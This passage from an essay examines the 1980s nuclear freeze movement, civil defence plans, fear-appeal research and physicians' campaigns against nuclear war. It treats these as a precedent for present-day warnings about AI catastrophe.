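# The 1980s nuclear freeze movement as a precedent for warnings about AI catastrophe

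## The nuclear threat of the early 1980s and the idea of efficacy

The nuclear freeze movement was an American campaign in the early 1980s that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a mutual, verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners warned of a catastrophe that no household could prevent on its own, and asked people to press their government to prevent it. Many people who now warn of an artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe are asking for something similar, so the freeze is an obvious precedent for them to study. Pollsters, psychologists and historians followed the movement closely and still disagree about what it achieved.

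### The arms race after 1979

For most of the 1970s, détente had eased tensions between the two superpowers, and they had signed treaties limiting some of their weapons. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's history of the Reagan administration's dealings with the movement, describes how quickly détente ended. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan on Christmas Eve 1979. The Senate never ratified SALT II, the next treaty on long-range weapons. President Jimmy Carter began pushing for the MX, a missile with ten warheads that could each strike a different target. He also signed Presidential Directive 59, which made "limited nuclear war", in which each side uses some of its nuclear weapons and then stops, part of official American policy.

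Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, puts the American and Soviet arsenals of the early 1980s at "tens of thousands of warheads" and growing. The Soviet Union had medium-range SS-20 missiles in Europe, and NATO planned to respond by placing American Pershing II and cruise missiles in its European member countries. People living there had reason to think that a "limited" nuclear war would be fought in Europe.

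Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 and enlarged the build-up with the country's largest peacetime defence budget to date. His officials also talked about nuclear war more freely than most people were used to. Alexander Haig, his first secretary of state, told members of Congress that if a conventional war broke out in Europe the United States might fire a nuclear weapon "for demonstrative purposes". Reagan told reporters that he could imagine the two sides using battlefield nuclear weapons against troops "without it bringing either one of the major powers to pushing the button". Cortright, who ran the disarmament group SANE in those years and is not a neutral witness, cites both remarks as loose talk. They can be defended on the grounds that a threat deters nobody if the other side is sure you would never carry it out, and that Reagan had inherited the doctrine behind them from Carter.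 But a voter who heard them on the news had no way to tell a signal to Moscow from a plan, and the administration was also reviving schemes for shelters and evacuation.

The main events ran as follows.

- December 1979: NATO decides to station the new missiles in Western Europe and offers the Soviet Union talks about them. Soviet troops enter Afghanistan.
- April 1980: Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, publishes the proposal for a freeze.
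- July 1980: Carter signs Presidential Directive 59.
- November 1980: Reagan wins the presidency. Voters in western Massachusetts approve a freeze referendum on the same day.
- August 1981: The administration announces that it will produce neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation.
- November 1981: Reagan proposes the "zero option": NATO will cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scraps its own.
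- June 1982: Somewhere between 750,000 and a million people rally for a freeze in New York.
- March 1983: Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against missiles.
- May 1983: The House of Representatives passes a non-binding freeze resolution.
- November 1983: The ABC network broadcasts *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The first Pershing II missiles reach West Germany.
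- January 1984: Reagan tells Congress that a nuclear war "cannot be won, and must never be fought".
- November 1984: Reagan wins re-election.
- December 1987: Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sign the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which abolishes the SS-20s, the Pershing IIs and the ground-launched cruise missiles.

### Fear appeals, from tooth decay to smoking

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by showing them a threat. Much of what Americans heard about nuclear war in the early 1980s fits that description. The experimental study of fear appeals began with lectures on tooth decay.

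In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) tested three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene with 200 high-school students in Connecticut. All three gave the same facts and advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate one described these dangers more drily, and the minimal one hardly mentioned them. A fourth group served as a control. The students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, straight after it, and a week later. Those who heard the strong version rated it more interesting but also disliked it the most, and their dental habits did not change significantly. The minimal version changed habits the most, and its audience was also the most resistant to a later argument against the lecture. Janis and Feshbach argued that the strong lecture aroused more fear than its reassuring advice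 could relieve, and that people in this state have a motive to ignore the threat or play it down.

That pattern, which would be bad news for anyone with something frightening to report, did not hold generally. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* describes an experiment in which Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to take a free tetanus shot with a high-fear message than with a moderate one. Boster and Mongeau, in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, trace the modern debate to this kind of contradiction, in which more fear sometimes produced more compliance and sometimes less.

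*A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (Rogers, 1975) divides a fear appeal into three parts: how bad the event would be, how probable it is, and how well the recommended response protects against it. In this theory, attitudes change more because the audience weighs these parts than because it is frightened. Researchers call the belief about the third part response efficacy. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) added a fourth part, self-efficacy, which is a person's belief that he or she can carry out the recommended action. In the study, 153 student smokers read made-up educational essays that varied in how serious and how likely the diseases of smoking sounded, how much quitting would help, and how able smokers are to quit. Intentions to quit rose when disease seemed more likely and when quitting seemed more useful. Self-efficacy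 also raised intentions to quit, and it changed the effects of those two factors.

### Witte's model, step by step

The communication researcher Kim Witte thought Rogers's theory could explain when fear appeals work but not when they fail or backfire. She meant her extended parallel process model, published in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), to explain both. Witte describes the model in detail in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

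People who meet a frightening message first judge whether the threat is serious and whether it could happen to them. If they decide that either answer is no, they give the message no further thought. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health authorities urged some 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and easy, but few households did it because people did not believe that their own homes were dangerous.

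If the threat seems serious and personal, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. If the message doesn't cover these points, they rely on experience and prior belief. People who answer yes to both questions act against the threat itself, which Witte calls danger control. For example, a sunbather who learns about skin cancer buys sunscreen. If either answer is no, the threat and the fear remain, but people don't think they can reduce the danger, so they try to reduce the fear instead. Witte calls this fear control. It includes avoiding the subject, denying the risk, and "reactance", which means turning against the message or its sender as manipulative.

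Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act or give up. They switch from acting to giving up at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People with high perceived efficacy never reach it, so each increase in threat produces more action, while people with low perceived efficacy pass it almost at once. At intermediate levels of efficacy, a more frightening message produces more action up to some level of threat, beyond which people give up. This account fits the findings on both tetanus shots and teeth, but it fits them rather easily. Threat and efficacy have no common unit, so it is simpler to say afterwards where the critical point must have been than to predict it.

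Witte uses the psychologist Paul Slovic's map of public risk perceptions to classify fallout from nuclear weapons as high threat and low efficacy, along with radioactive waste and reactor accidents. Her model therefore predicts that people will feel a great deal of fear and put much effort into managing it, but do little about the danger. She also cites a French poll taken after the Chernobyl reactor disaster, when European governments were telling people that their own reactors were safe. Among people living near two nuclear power stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and another 43% wanted to hear about preventing accidents and about the effects of exposure.

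Two meta-analyses have tested this prediction. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, the more frightening message had a modest but real effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Messages were more effective when they included a statement about efficacy. Those without one did not backfire, though the strong form of the theory requires that they do. *Threatening Communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, gives Witte's theory more support. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured subsequent behaviour. In those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), but only six studies qualified. The two analyses make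 it fairly likely that fear without efficacy achieves less, but leave it doubtful that fear without efficacy makes matters worse.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of efficacy separately across 158 comparisons. Fear appeals were stronger when they told people that the recommended action works. Telling people that they are able to do it had no detectable added effect, though the evidence on this point is thin because only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of information separately. If the finding is right, confidence in the remedy matters most, and that confidence was scarce in the case of nuclear war.

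### Four kinds of efficacy and one petition

Suppose a canvasser in Massachusetts in 1982 asks a woman to sign a petition for a nuclear freeze. Her self-efficacy, the belief that she can take the recommended action, is as high as it can be, because she only has to write her name. But her response efficacy, the belief that the action would reduce the threat, may be close to zero.

Two other beliefs affect whether she signs, and the health experiments seldom had reason to measure them. Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can reach a goal that none could reach alone. She might think, for instance, that she and her neighbours could collect enough names to put the freeze on the ballot. Volunteers in the western part of her state had done so in 1980, with about 12,000 signatures. Political efficacy is the belief that citizens, including oneself, can influence what government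 does. She could be quite sure they could get the freeze on the ballot and still expect the White House to ignore the result.

In the tetanus case, all of this reduces to one medical question, whether the vaccine works, and a doctor can answer it. The vaccine also protects the person who takes it whatever anybody else decides. The petition works only if enough other people sign, Congress takes notice, the president changes course and the Soviet leadership agrees. One signature will almost never decide any of that, so an honest canvasser cannot promise the woman that signing will make her safer. He can say that a million signatures might, but that is a claim about collective and political efficacy, and to believe it she has to trust many strangers.

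One could stretch Witte's model to fit by treating "join the movement" as the recommended response and counting the other two beliefs as part of response efficacy. That seems reasonable, but the experiments behind the model provide much less support for this version. Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. Eleven of their comparisons dealt with the environment, where one person's effort often makes little difference, and there the average effect was about 0.06, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. Eleven comparisons are not many, and messages about the environment can ask for many different things, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if the model applied less well to collective action.

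The fit is worst over protest. When Witte lists what people living next to a reactor might do to manage their fear, she includes "angry protests", as a form of reactance, alongside denial and looking away. A freeze campaigner would have put a protest march under danger control, as the one thing an ordinary citizen could do about the bomb. Which of them is right depends on whether protest can move a government, and no experiment on dental hygiene will settle that. (Radon, as Witte notes, needed action from individuals and none from government, which is why it suits her model so well.)

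Another way to give frightened people something to do was to offer them a remedy that individual households could use, like sunscreen or a tetanus shot. The federal government offered such remedies, but physicians and freeze campaigners thought that offering them was itself dangerous. The underlying dispute was over what to tell people, and ask them to do, about a threat that only governments can remove. Anyone who issues a warning of this kind has to answer that question.

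## The case for civil defence

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which President Carter created in 1979 by merging several disaster offices, proposed that people leave the cities before the missiles came and use earth to shield themselves from the fallout. The plan's supporters in Congress believed it could save tens of millions of lives. So did a number of private writers, some of whom did not trust the government to organise it. They thought the popular belief that everybody would die was false and stopped people from taking steps that could keep them alive.

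### Why preparation might save lives

In *Don't Plan to Die*, published in Reason in 1982, the plant ecologist Bruce Clayton wrote that he thought the superpowers' arsenals could kill about half the population of either warring country. He disputed the claim that they could kill everyone on earth several times over. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 5,600 people per kiloton, and multiplying that by the 10 million kilotons of a large war gives 56 billion dead. But a bomb ten times as powerful does damage only about twice as far away, and the calculation requires the world's population to be crowded as densely as central Hiroshima's. The two sides had also aimed many of their warheads at each other's missiles.

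The overkill calculation is wrong, but he overstates his case in places. A 10-megaton bomb has about twice the damage radius of a 1-megaton bomb and so damages about four times the area, which makes it much more than "twice as dangerous". He also denies that Hiroshima had a firestorm, but it did.

Beyond the blast and heat, the main danger is fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion at ground level. It can arrive within half an hour nearby, or after five to ten hours in a town 100 or 200 miles away. It decays quickly at first. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls about tenfold with each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. (It is roughly proportional to time to the power of −1.2.) If a town's dose rate were 1,000 roentgens an hour, a severe level, one hour after the explosion, it would fall to about 100 after seven hours and about 10 after two days.

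| Time since the explosion | Dose rate outdoors, in roentgens per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 |
| 7 hours | 100 |
| 49 hours (about 2 days) | 10 |
| 343 hours (about 2 weeks) | 1 |

Someone who stayed outdoors for the whole two weeks would take about 3,400 roentgens, about 2,700 of them in the first two days. According to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, between 200 and 450 roentgens kill about half of those exposed, and more than 600 kill within two weeks. But three feet of packed earth lets through only about a thousandth of the radiation. A person in a well-covered trench would take three or four roentgens, which has no visible effect.

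The town would still be unsafe after two weeks, and anyone who then went back to living outdoors would receive more than 100 roentgens in the first week. But the worst of the danger would have passed, and a family could survive that period with a shovel and some stored water. The decay rule is easy to misstate. A man quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *$3,950 Bunker Has Critics, No Takers*, a 1985 report on a private shelter, put the decay at 9% every seven hours. At that rate, half the radiation would remain after two days, but the true figure is about a hundredth.

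This physics was behind the most ridiculed remark of the debate. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, made it in a 1982 interview with Robert Scheer of the Los Angeles Times, according to Truthdig's obituary, *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided 'Enough Shovels' Remark*. U.S. News & World Report quoted it that April as "Everybody's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around," in an article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's information packet *Civil Defense and the Effects of Nuclear War* (1982). Jones was describing a hole covered with a couple of doors and three feet of dirt, and he said, "It's the dirt that does it."

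Jones was less optimistic than that makes him sound. According to Truthdig, he also warned that without adequate protection "half the people in the country" would die and recovery would take "a couple of generations". When senators questioned him angrily in March 1982, he denied having meant that a nuclear war was winnable. He was right that dirt offers protection, but his claim that "everybody" would survive was indefensible, because FEMA's own planners expected one American in five to die even if their plan worked.

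### Crisis relocation planning

Federal planners had turned from city shelters to evacuation in the mid-1970s, and FEMA called its version crisis relocation. The agency identified some 400 areas at high risk from the direct effects of an attack. According to GAO, these were 63 areas around missile fields, bomber bases and submarine ports, about 250 metropolitan areas with more than 50,000 people, and about 100 other places of military or economic importance. By FEMA's count, some 145 million people, nearly two-thirds of the population, lived in these areas. The plan depended on their having a few days to evacuate before an attack.

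The evacuees would go to "host areas", mostly small towns and countryside. The Texas Observer (1980) reports that there would usually be two evacuees for each resident, and that some people from Houston would have to travel more than 100 miles. Telephone directories would carry maps and instructions. On arrival each person would get 40 square feet of floor in a school, church or other public building, and many would spend their first days piling earth against the walls. If fallout was approaching, people would crowd into shelters with about 10 square feet each. *Preliminary evaluation of crisis-relocation fallout-shelter options* found that upgraded buildings could in principle provide enough shelter in most of the country.

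FEMA assumed it would have three to seven days to move everyone. It thought a surprise attack very unlikely because the Soviet Union would have to either evacuate its own cities first, which American intelligence would detect, or leave their inhabitants exposed to retaliation. In a March 1982 paper in the Congressional Research Service packet, FEMA claimed that relocation might raise the share of people who survived from 40% to as much as 80%. U.S. News reported this as a fall in deaths from about 139 million to 46 million, in a country of 231 million. According to the same FEMA paper, success depended on good plans, working systems to carry them out, and several days' warning. FEMA estimated that the programme would cost $4.2 billion over seven years, and requested $252 million, or about $1.10 per American, for the first year, 1983.

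Members of the House had made the moral case the previous October. Ike Skelton of Missouri, whose district had 150 missile silos, said the Air Force had spent $124 million on strengthening them while the government was spending less than $100 million on protecting the entire population. Newt Gingrich of Georgia replied, "We harden missiles, but we do not harden human beings." Ken Kramer of Colorado objected to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that peace rests on each side's ability to destroy the other, because it made the American people "unwitting pawns". Paul Ramsey, a Christian ethicist at Princeton, had gone further in a 1979 debate in the magazine Worldview. He suspected that many who called evacuation infeasible really opposed it because they had accepted a strategy of holding cities hostage.

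William Hughes of New Jersey cited FEMA's estimate that an earlier version of the plan would cost $20 for each life saved. The 1982 version works out at about $45, assuming that the war happens and the plan works. If there were a 1% chance of such a war and a 10% chance that the evacuation would succeed, the cost would rise to $45,000 per expected life saved. Governments often pay more than that to save a life, so the evacuation could be worth planning even if it would probably fail.

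The plan's weak point is that it might make war more likely. On the same assumptions, if the plan raised the chance of war from 1% to about 1.07%, the extra expected deaths would cancel out all the lives saved. Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations, thought the danger was much larger. In the Worldview debate he argued that an evacuation would look to the other side like preparation for an attack, and that neither side would wait for it to finish. Supporters saw more danger in being unable to evacuate. Kramer imagined the Soviet Union emptying its cities a day at a time and then issuing an ultimatum to a president who could not empty his. FEMA accordingly listed deterrence among the programme's purposes. David Johnson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of the plan, admitted in the same debate that nobody could know how it would affect the chance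 of war.

Evacuees would also have had no assurance of safety where they went. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) that evacuation "will save many lives" if people have time to find or build shelter and the enemy attacks the places they have left without also targeting the places they have gone to. The United States could not control the last condition. Noel Gayler, a retired admiral who had helped select targets in the Soviet Union, told U.S. News that if a country evacuated its cities he would "target the evacuation areas". FEMA's 80% was also an estimate of initial survival only. GAO noted that staying alive afterwards might depend on food, water and medical supplies, and physicians thought the case for preparation failed on this point.

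### Doing it without the government

*Don't Plan to Die* came with a sidebar of advice by Robert Poole, who began by telling readers not to depend on the government. He called crisis relocation a "nonstarter", because host communities did not want the evacuees and Congress was unlikely to pay. He feared that its failure would discredit civil defence as a whole. For people preparing on their own, he recommended Clayton's book *Life after Doomsday* and *Nuclear War Survival Skills* by Cresson Kearny, a civil engineer who had developed his methods at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the early 1970s. Kearny's $9.95 manual taught readers to improvise cheap shelters and radiation detectors and to look after their own food and water. Many of its ideas came from Soviet civil defence manuals.

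Clayton claimed that an informed and prepared family could have a nearly 100% chance of long-term survival. This is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that the arsenals could kill half the country, unless the family also lived in the right place. His argument about the effect of exaggeration is more convincing. He complained that antinuclear writers had persuaded people that survival was impossible, and he argued that people who believe this won't prepare. Witte's model predicts much the same of people who see a grave threat and no way of reducing it.

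Kearny's readers had to decide only whether they could build the shelter (self-efficacy) and whether it would stop the radiation (response efficacy). The second question could mostly be answered with physics, much as medical evidence can show whether a tetanus shot works. A family's trench protects them whether or not their neighbours dig one, and it does not depend on action by Congress or the Soviet government.

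FEMA asked even less of households in advance, since most people had nothing to do until a crisis came. Then they would look up a map, drive to a host area and pick up a shovel. These tasks were easy, so self-efficacy should have been high. But the drive would help only if millions of other drivers kept moving and strangers in the host area took people in. To believe in the plan, a family also needed collective efficacy and confidence in FEMA.

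Neither remedy let a family influence whether there would be a war. FEMA claimed that civil defence would help deter one, but any such effect would come from having a national plan, and a family that learned its evacuation route would add almost nothing to that effect. Clayton wrote that the horrors of nuclear war justified "every plausible step" to prevent it, but his manual, like Kearny's, was for people who thought those steps might fail.

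### How towns, states and Congress responded

Some details of the civil defence plans were easy to mock. Time reported that under Washington's evacuation plan, drivers with odd-numbered licence plates would wait for those with even-numbered plates to leave first. Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982), a hostile account, singled out the emergency change-of-address cards meant to keep mail arriving. Even John Caswell, assistant director of civil defence for Houston and Harris County, told The Texas Observer that it would be "virtually impossible" to evacuate the whole city in time.

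Cambridge, Massachusetts, led the refusals, and Brattleboro in Vermont, Boulder County in Colorado and Sacramento County in California also declined to take part. By June 1982, according to GAO, 39 local governments had rejected key parts of the programme, mostly crisis relocation. They were few compared with the 3,135 jurisdictions that needed plans, but they included New York, Houston, San Francisco and Seattle. The programme relied on voluntary cooperation, contrary to Cortright's later claim that the administration ordered cities to plan for mass evacuation. However, in two of the four regions that GAO visited, state planners drew up plans for places whose local governments objected.

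Indifference probably did more damage than refusal. Most local governments helped planners gather information but did little to make the plans usable. State planners, whose salaries FEMA paid, tended to start with the smaller and easier places, and FEMA gave priority to areas around missile and bomber bases. By the end of fiscal year 1983, planners had finished 1,489 first-stage plans, which covered moving and receiving evacuees. The 30 most populous risk areas held about 84 million people, but only five of those areas had one. Nobody had finished a second-stage plan, which would have covered how to keep essential services and industries running. Virginia had assigned some of its counties to receive evacuees from Maryland and Washington with virtually no coordination between the three governments.

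Congress supported civil defence in principle but would not pay for the full plan. In 1980 it amended the law to call for a better programme that included relocation. On April 1, 1982, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee refused to fund the start of the new plan. Congress eventually granted $147.9 million of the $252.3 million that FEMA requested for 1983, and $169 million of the $253.5 million requested for 1984. The full bill could have been much larger than $4.2 billion. Protecting vital industries and their workers might have added as much as $6 billion, and the Center for Defense Information's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) put the eventual cost at possibly more than $10 billion.

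The cuts fell heavily on the parts of civil defence that ordinary people would have seen. FEMA had planned to put evacuation instructions in the telephone directories of areas containing a quarter of the at-risk population by the end of fiscal year 1983, but that programme received no money that year. Neither did the marking and stocking of shelters, and existing signs and supplies had already deteriorated so much that they were of little use. The private shelter in the Los Angeles Times report, priced at $3,950, had found no buyers. For fiscal year 1986 FEMA asked for $119.1 million for civil defence, less than Congress had provided in 1982, before the seven-year plan began.

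## The physicians' case that only prevention could help

In the early 1960s, some doctors in Boston asked who would treat the injured after a nuclear attack, and answered that almost nobody would. They concluded that the only useful thing medicine could do about nuclear war was to help prevent it. When Washington revived civil defence twenty years later, FEMA estimated how many Americans would be alive after an attack. A much larger group of physicians used the Boston doctors' argument against civil defence.

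### From a living room in Newton to the Nobel Prize

Bernard Lown was a Harvard cardiologist working on sudden cardiac death when a friend invited him to a speech about nuclear war. The speech convinced him that "sudden nuclear death" mattered more, and colleagues began meeting at his house in Newton, Massachusetts, to study it. In 1961 they formed Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR). *Chain Reactions* (Miller, 2018) describes the papers they published in the New England Journal of Medicine on May 31, 1962. The doctors simplified a congressional committee's scenario and assumed a 20-megaton bomb on Boston and an 8-megaton bomb on an air base about 20 miles away. The larger bomb would destroy everything within four miles, including deep shelters and most of the area's hospitals. Of the roughly 3.5 million people in greater Boston, about two million would die immediately and another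 million would need medical care. Many of those in shelters within 15 miles would suffocate or die under collapsing buildings.

Lown and his colleagues Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger wrote the paper on what doctors would do next. They expected patients to ask for euthanasia in numbers no doctor had ever faced, and found that the Hippocratic Oath and the profession's ethical codes gave no easy answer. They wrote that physicians must therefore explore "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war".

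Many doctors who worried about nuclear war in those years went into civil defence instead. *The American Community Looks at Civil Defense*, a University of Chicago study, describes the sort of plan they had in mind, with emergency stations around the edge of the bombed area and undamaged hospitals farther out. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) faded during the Vietnam War.

The psychiatrist Eric Chivian and others restarted Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) in 1978. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician working in Boston, was its president until 1983. In February 1980 PSR held a two-day symposium at Harvard on the medical consequences of nuclear war. *Physicians chart A-war's horrors* (Webbe, 1980) reports that the participants sent President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev a telegram calling medical disaster planning for nuclear war "meaningless" and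 recovery impossible. They asked both men to ban the use of nuclear weapons and begin dismantling them. A full-page version appeared in the New York Times on March 2. *We helped people grasp what a nuclear war would really be like* (Chivian, 2025) recalls that almost every department chair at Harvard Medical School and seven Nobel laureates signed it, and that Brezhnev sent a positive reply.

That June, Lown, Chivian, the radiologist Herbert Abrams and the cardiologist James Muller founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Three Soviet doctors joined them as founders six months later, including Evgueni Chazov, a cardiologist and Brezhnev's personal physician. Within five years IPPNW had 145,000 members in forty countries and had won the Nobel Peace Prize. PSR grew from about 4,000 doctors in the spring of 1981 to tens of thousands of health professionals.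 Most American physicians still took no side, according to *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a social history published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1985.

### One bomb on Detroit

The American College of Physicians, a large, mainstream body, adopted the argument in April 1982. Its paper *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* sets it out roughly as follows.

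1. A nuclear explosion over a city injures far more people than its hospitals could treat.
2. Hospitals, doctors and nurses are concentrated near the centre, so the same explosion destroys most of them. In Hiroshima the bomb killed 65 of the 150 doctors outright and wounded most of the others. Of 1,780 nurses, 1,654 were dead or too badly hurt to work.
3. Adequate treatment is therefore impossible.
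4. When doctors cannot treat a condition, their duty is to prevent it.

To show how much care severe burns require, the College described a 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85% of his body. He received 281 units of plasma and 147 units of red blood cells, and surgeons operated on him six times. He died on the 33rd day. One bomb would produce tens of thousands of severe burn cases.

Abrams (1986), in *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World*, did the sums for Detroit. He started from the Office of Technology Assessment's estimate for a single one-megaton bomb exploding 6,000 feet above the city at night, without warning. Of 4.3 million people, 470,000 would die and 630,000 would be injured, about 409,000 of them with burns. (The College quoted lower figures from the same study, 250,000 dead and 500,000 injured.)

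Abrams had already estimated that an all-out attack would injure 32 million Americans and leave 2.12 million of them with burns over more than a fifth of the body. Detroit's injured would make up about 2% of the 32 million, so he assigned the city 2% of the burn cases, or about 42,000 people who would need a bed in a burn unit. The country had 1,346 such beds. If Michigan had a proportionate 4% of them, it had 54. About a quarter of those would be lost with Detroit's hospitals, leaving 41 beds, with more than a thousand patients for each.

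| | Needed for Detroit | Left in Michigan | Left in the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn beds | 42,000 | 41 | 1,333 |
| Intensive care beds | 134,000 | 1,900 | 61,000 |
| All hospital beds | 352,000 | 41,000 | about 1,337,000 |
| Units of whole blood | 1.28 million | 1,800 | 57,000 |

The shortage of burn beds does not depend much on the assumptions. Even if every burn bed in the United States were emptied for these victims, there would be about 32 patients for each bed. Few beds would come free, since patients in one military burn unit stayed two months on average. The figure of 42,000 is also probably too low. A much larger share of the injured would have burns in Detroit than in Abrams's all-out attack, and if the same fraction of those burns were critical, the city would need about 95,000 beds. Lown's figures were cruder. In a 1981 interview reported by Orville in *Prevention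 When There is No Cure*, he said that 20 or 30 burn victims would fill Boston's capacity and that the country had 200 intensive burn beds. Abrams's total is much higher, but still far too small.

The last column looks less hopeless for everyone else. American community hospitals were about 73% full on a normal day, which would leave some 360,000 beds empty across the country, slightly more than Detroit would need. Abrams also found that there would be enough doctors and nurses if they could be brought to the city. That would be very hard with the surrounding roads wrecked, and treatment would be urgent. In one study of severe burns, 63% of patients admitted within two hours died, against 88% of those whose treatment began 6 to 23 hours after the injury. But many people with broken bones, cuts and smaller burns could get care in Toledo or Chicago. "No adequate response" is therefore a fair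 description of what medicine could offer after a single bomb on Detroit, since it would fail most of the worst injured, though it would still save many others.

### The worst case, and the missing step

An all-out attack would leave no undamaged country to send help. Abrams modeled such an attack using a government scenario in which 6,559 megatons fall on the United States, and counted every doctor and hospital in the cities as lost. That would leave 48,000 doctors for 32 million injured people, or one for every 663, and 64 patients for each hospital bed.

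Critics complained that the doctors always assumed the worst. Michael Prophet, a British health official, told a meeting at the Royal College of Physicians in 1982 that "we cannot base our plans" on the very worst case, according to Wellcome Collection. Abrams did call his scenario a worst case, but it has 93 million survivors, about as many as FEMA expected if nobody evacuated. He replied that his figures could be somewhat wrong without changing the scale of the disparity. Even if every doctor and hospital in the country had come through untouched, there would still be 86 injured people per doctor and about 15 patients per bed.

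Physicians for Civil Defense's *Activist Doctors Still Disseminating Flawed, Dangerous Advice on Nuclear Weapons* (2015) contains a better objection, which is that PSR's casualty forecasts assume people take no protective measures. Shelters and evacuation are meant to reduce the number of patients who would need hospital beds. If doctors cannot treat radiation sickness, that is a reason to prevent it, and sheltering in a trench is a form of prevention. By Abrams's figures, a third of the population would face initial fallout of 3,000 to 10,000 rads an hour. Even at the upper end, if that is the rate an hour after the explosion, three feet of earth would hold the two-week dose to about 34 rads, which few people would notice.

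Civil defence is not necessarily useless just because doctors cannot treat the casualties, but the doctors also gave other reasons for rejecting it. They argued that shelters near the explosion would kill their occupants, and that people leaving shelters farther away would find no power, clean water, transport or drugs. Lown thought evacuation absurd in a New England winter and, like Morgenthau, feared how an adversary would interpret it. These are serious arguments, but they concern engineering, economics and strategy, on which doctors have no special authority.

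Some doctors continued to plan for nuclear war. The California Medical Association resolved to work with the state on plans for the medical consequences of "limited or all-out nuclear war", according to Fort Freedom's *California Medical Association on Nuclear War Preparedness* (1983), a document from a site hostile to PSR. The American College of Physicians thought such planning futile, but its position paper also asked for doctors to be trained to sort and treat blast, burn and radiation injuries in case of a reactor accident. The same skills would be useful around the edges of a bombed city.

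### The "bombing run"

Chivian thinks the physicians succeeded where earlier campaigners had not because they put the physics of the bomb into medical language. They talked about skull fractures instead of the force of the explosion, and third-degree burns instead of fireball temperatures. This approach led to a talk that insiders called the "bombing run". Caldicott, its best-known speaker, travelled from city to city describing what a bomb would do to her audience's own city.

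She drew about 1,000 people at Harvard in March 1981, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Panel Stresses Danger of Arms Race*. In Cleveland that April, she urged her audience to treat nuclear weapons as a medical matter and set aside the politics and economics (The City Club of Cleveland, *The Medical Implications of Nuclear War*, 1981). A week later in San Francisco, she described people decapitated, "sucked out of buildings" and suffocated in their shelters, according to *This Date in UCSF History* (1981) in Synapse, the student newspaper of the medical campus there. She said that survivors would come out after two weeks to hundreds of thousands of corpses, with no more Bach or Brahms, and that "we're talking about extinction."

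The report credits her with the claim that a one-megaton bomb equals 20 million tons of TNT and would obliterate everything within 30 miles. A megaton is one million tons. The College estimated that such a bomb would destroy 70 square miles, a circle with a radius of less than five miles. A circle with a 30-mile radius is about forty times as large. The newspaper may have garbled the first figure, but even the 20-megaton bomb in the 1962 papers would cause total destruction only within four miles. The real numbers were terrible enough, and exaggerating them gave people like the survival writer Bruce Clayton an easy target.

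Caldicott's arguments about arms control were even weaker than those about injuries. According to the same report, she told her audience that the Soviet Union had signed both SALT treaties and the United States had not. Both countries had signed both, though the Senate never ratified the second. She advised doctors whose patients asked about the Russians to answer, "I'm worried about your children." That reply is effective but doesn't answer the question. A Pentagon spokesman, asked about her views, said that the purpose of strong forces was to avoid a war, because "the best way to get into a war" was to be unprepared for one. He too was recommending prevention, and the medical evidence about burn beds can't be used to decide whether his method or Caldicott's was better.

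Physicians knew they were open to this criticism. Lown and his fellow founders of IPPNW answered in 1981 that doctors are used to explaining difficult science to the public, which already trusts them on matters of life and death. Alexander Leaf, chief of medicine at Massachusetts General Hospital, was more modest. In a 1989 article that Chivian quotes, he conceded that nuclear war "basically involves political, economic, and military issues" and that health professionals have no special expertise in these. But he argued that society had made them guardians of its health, so they had to speak when a danger to it was this large. Leaf's argument justifies doctors in describing the danger, but it gives them no more standing than anyone else to recommend a particular arms policy.

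### Refusing the Pentagon's beds

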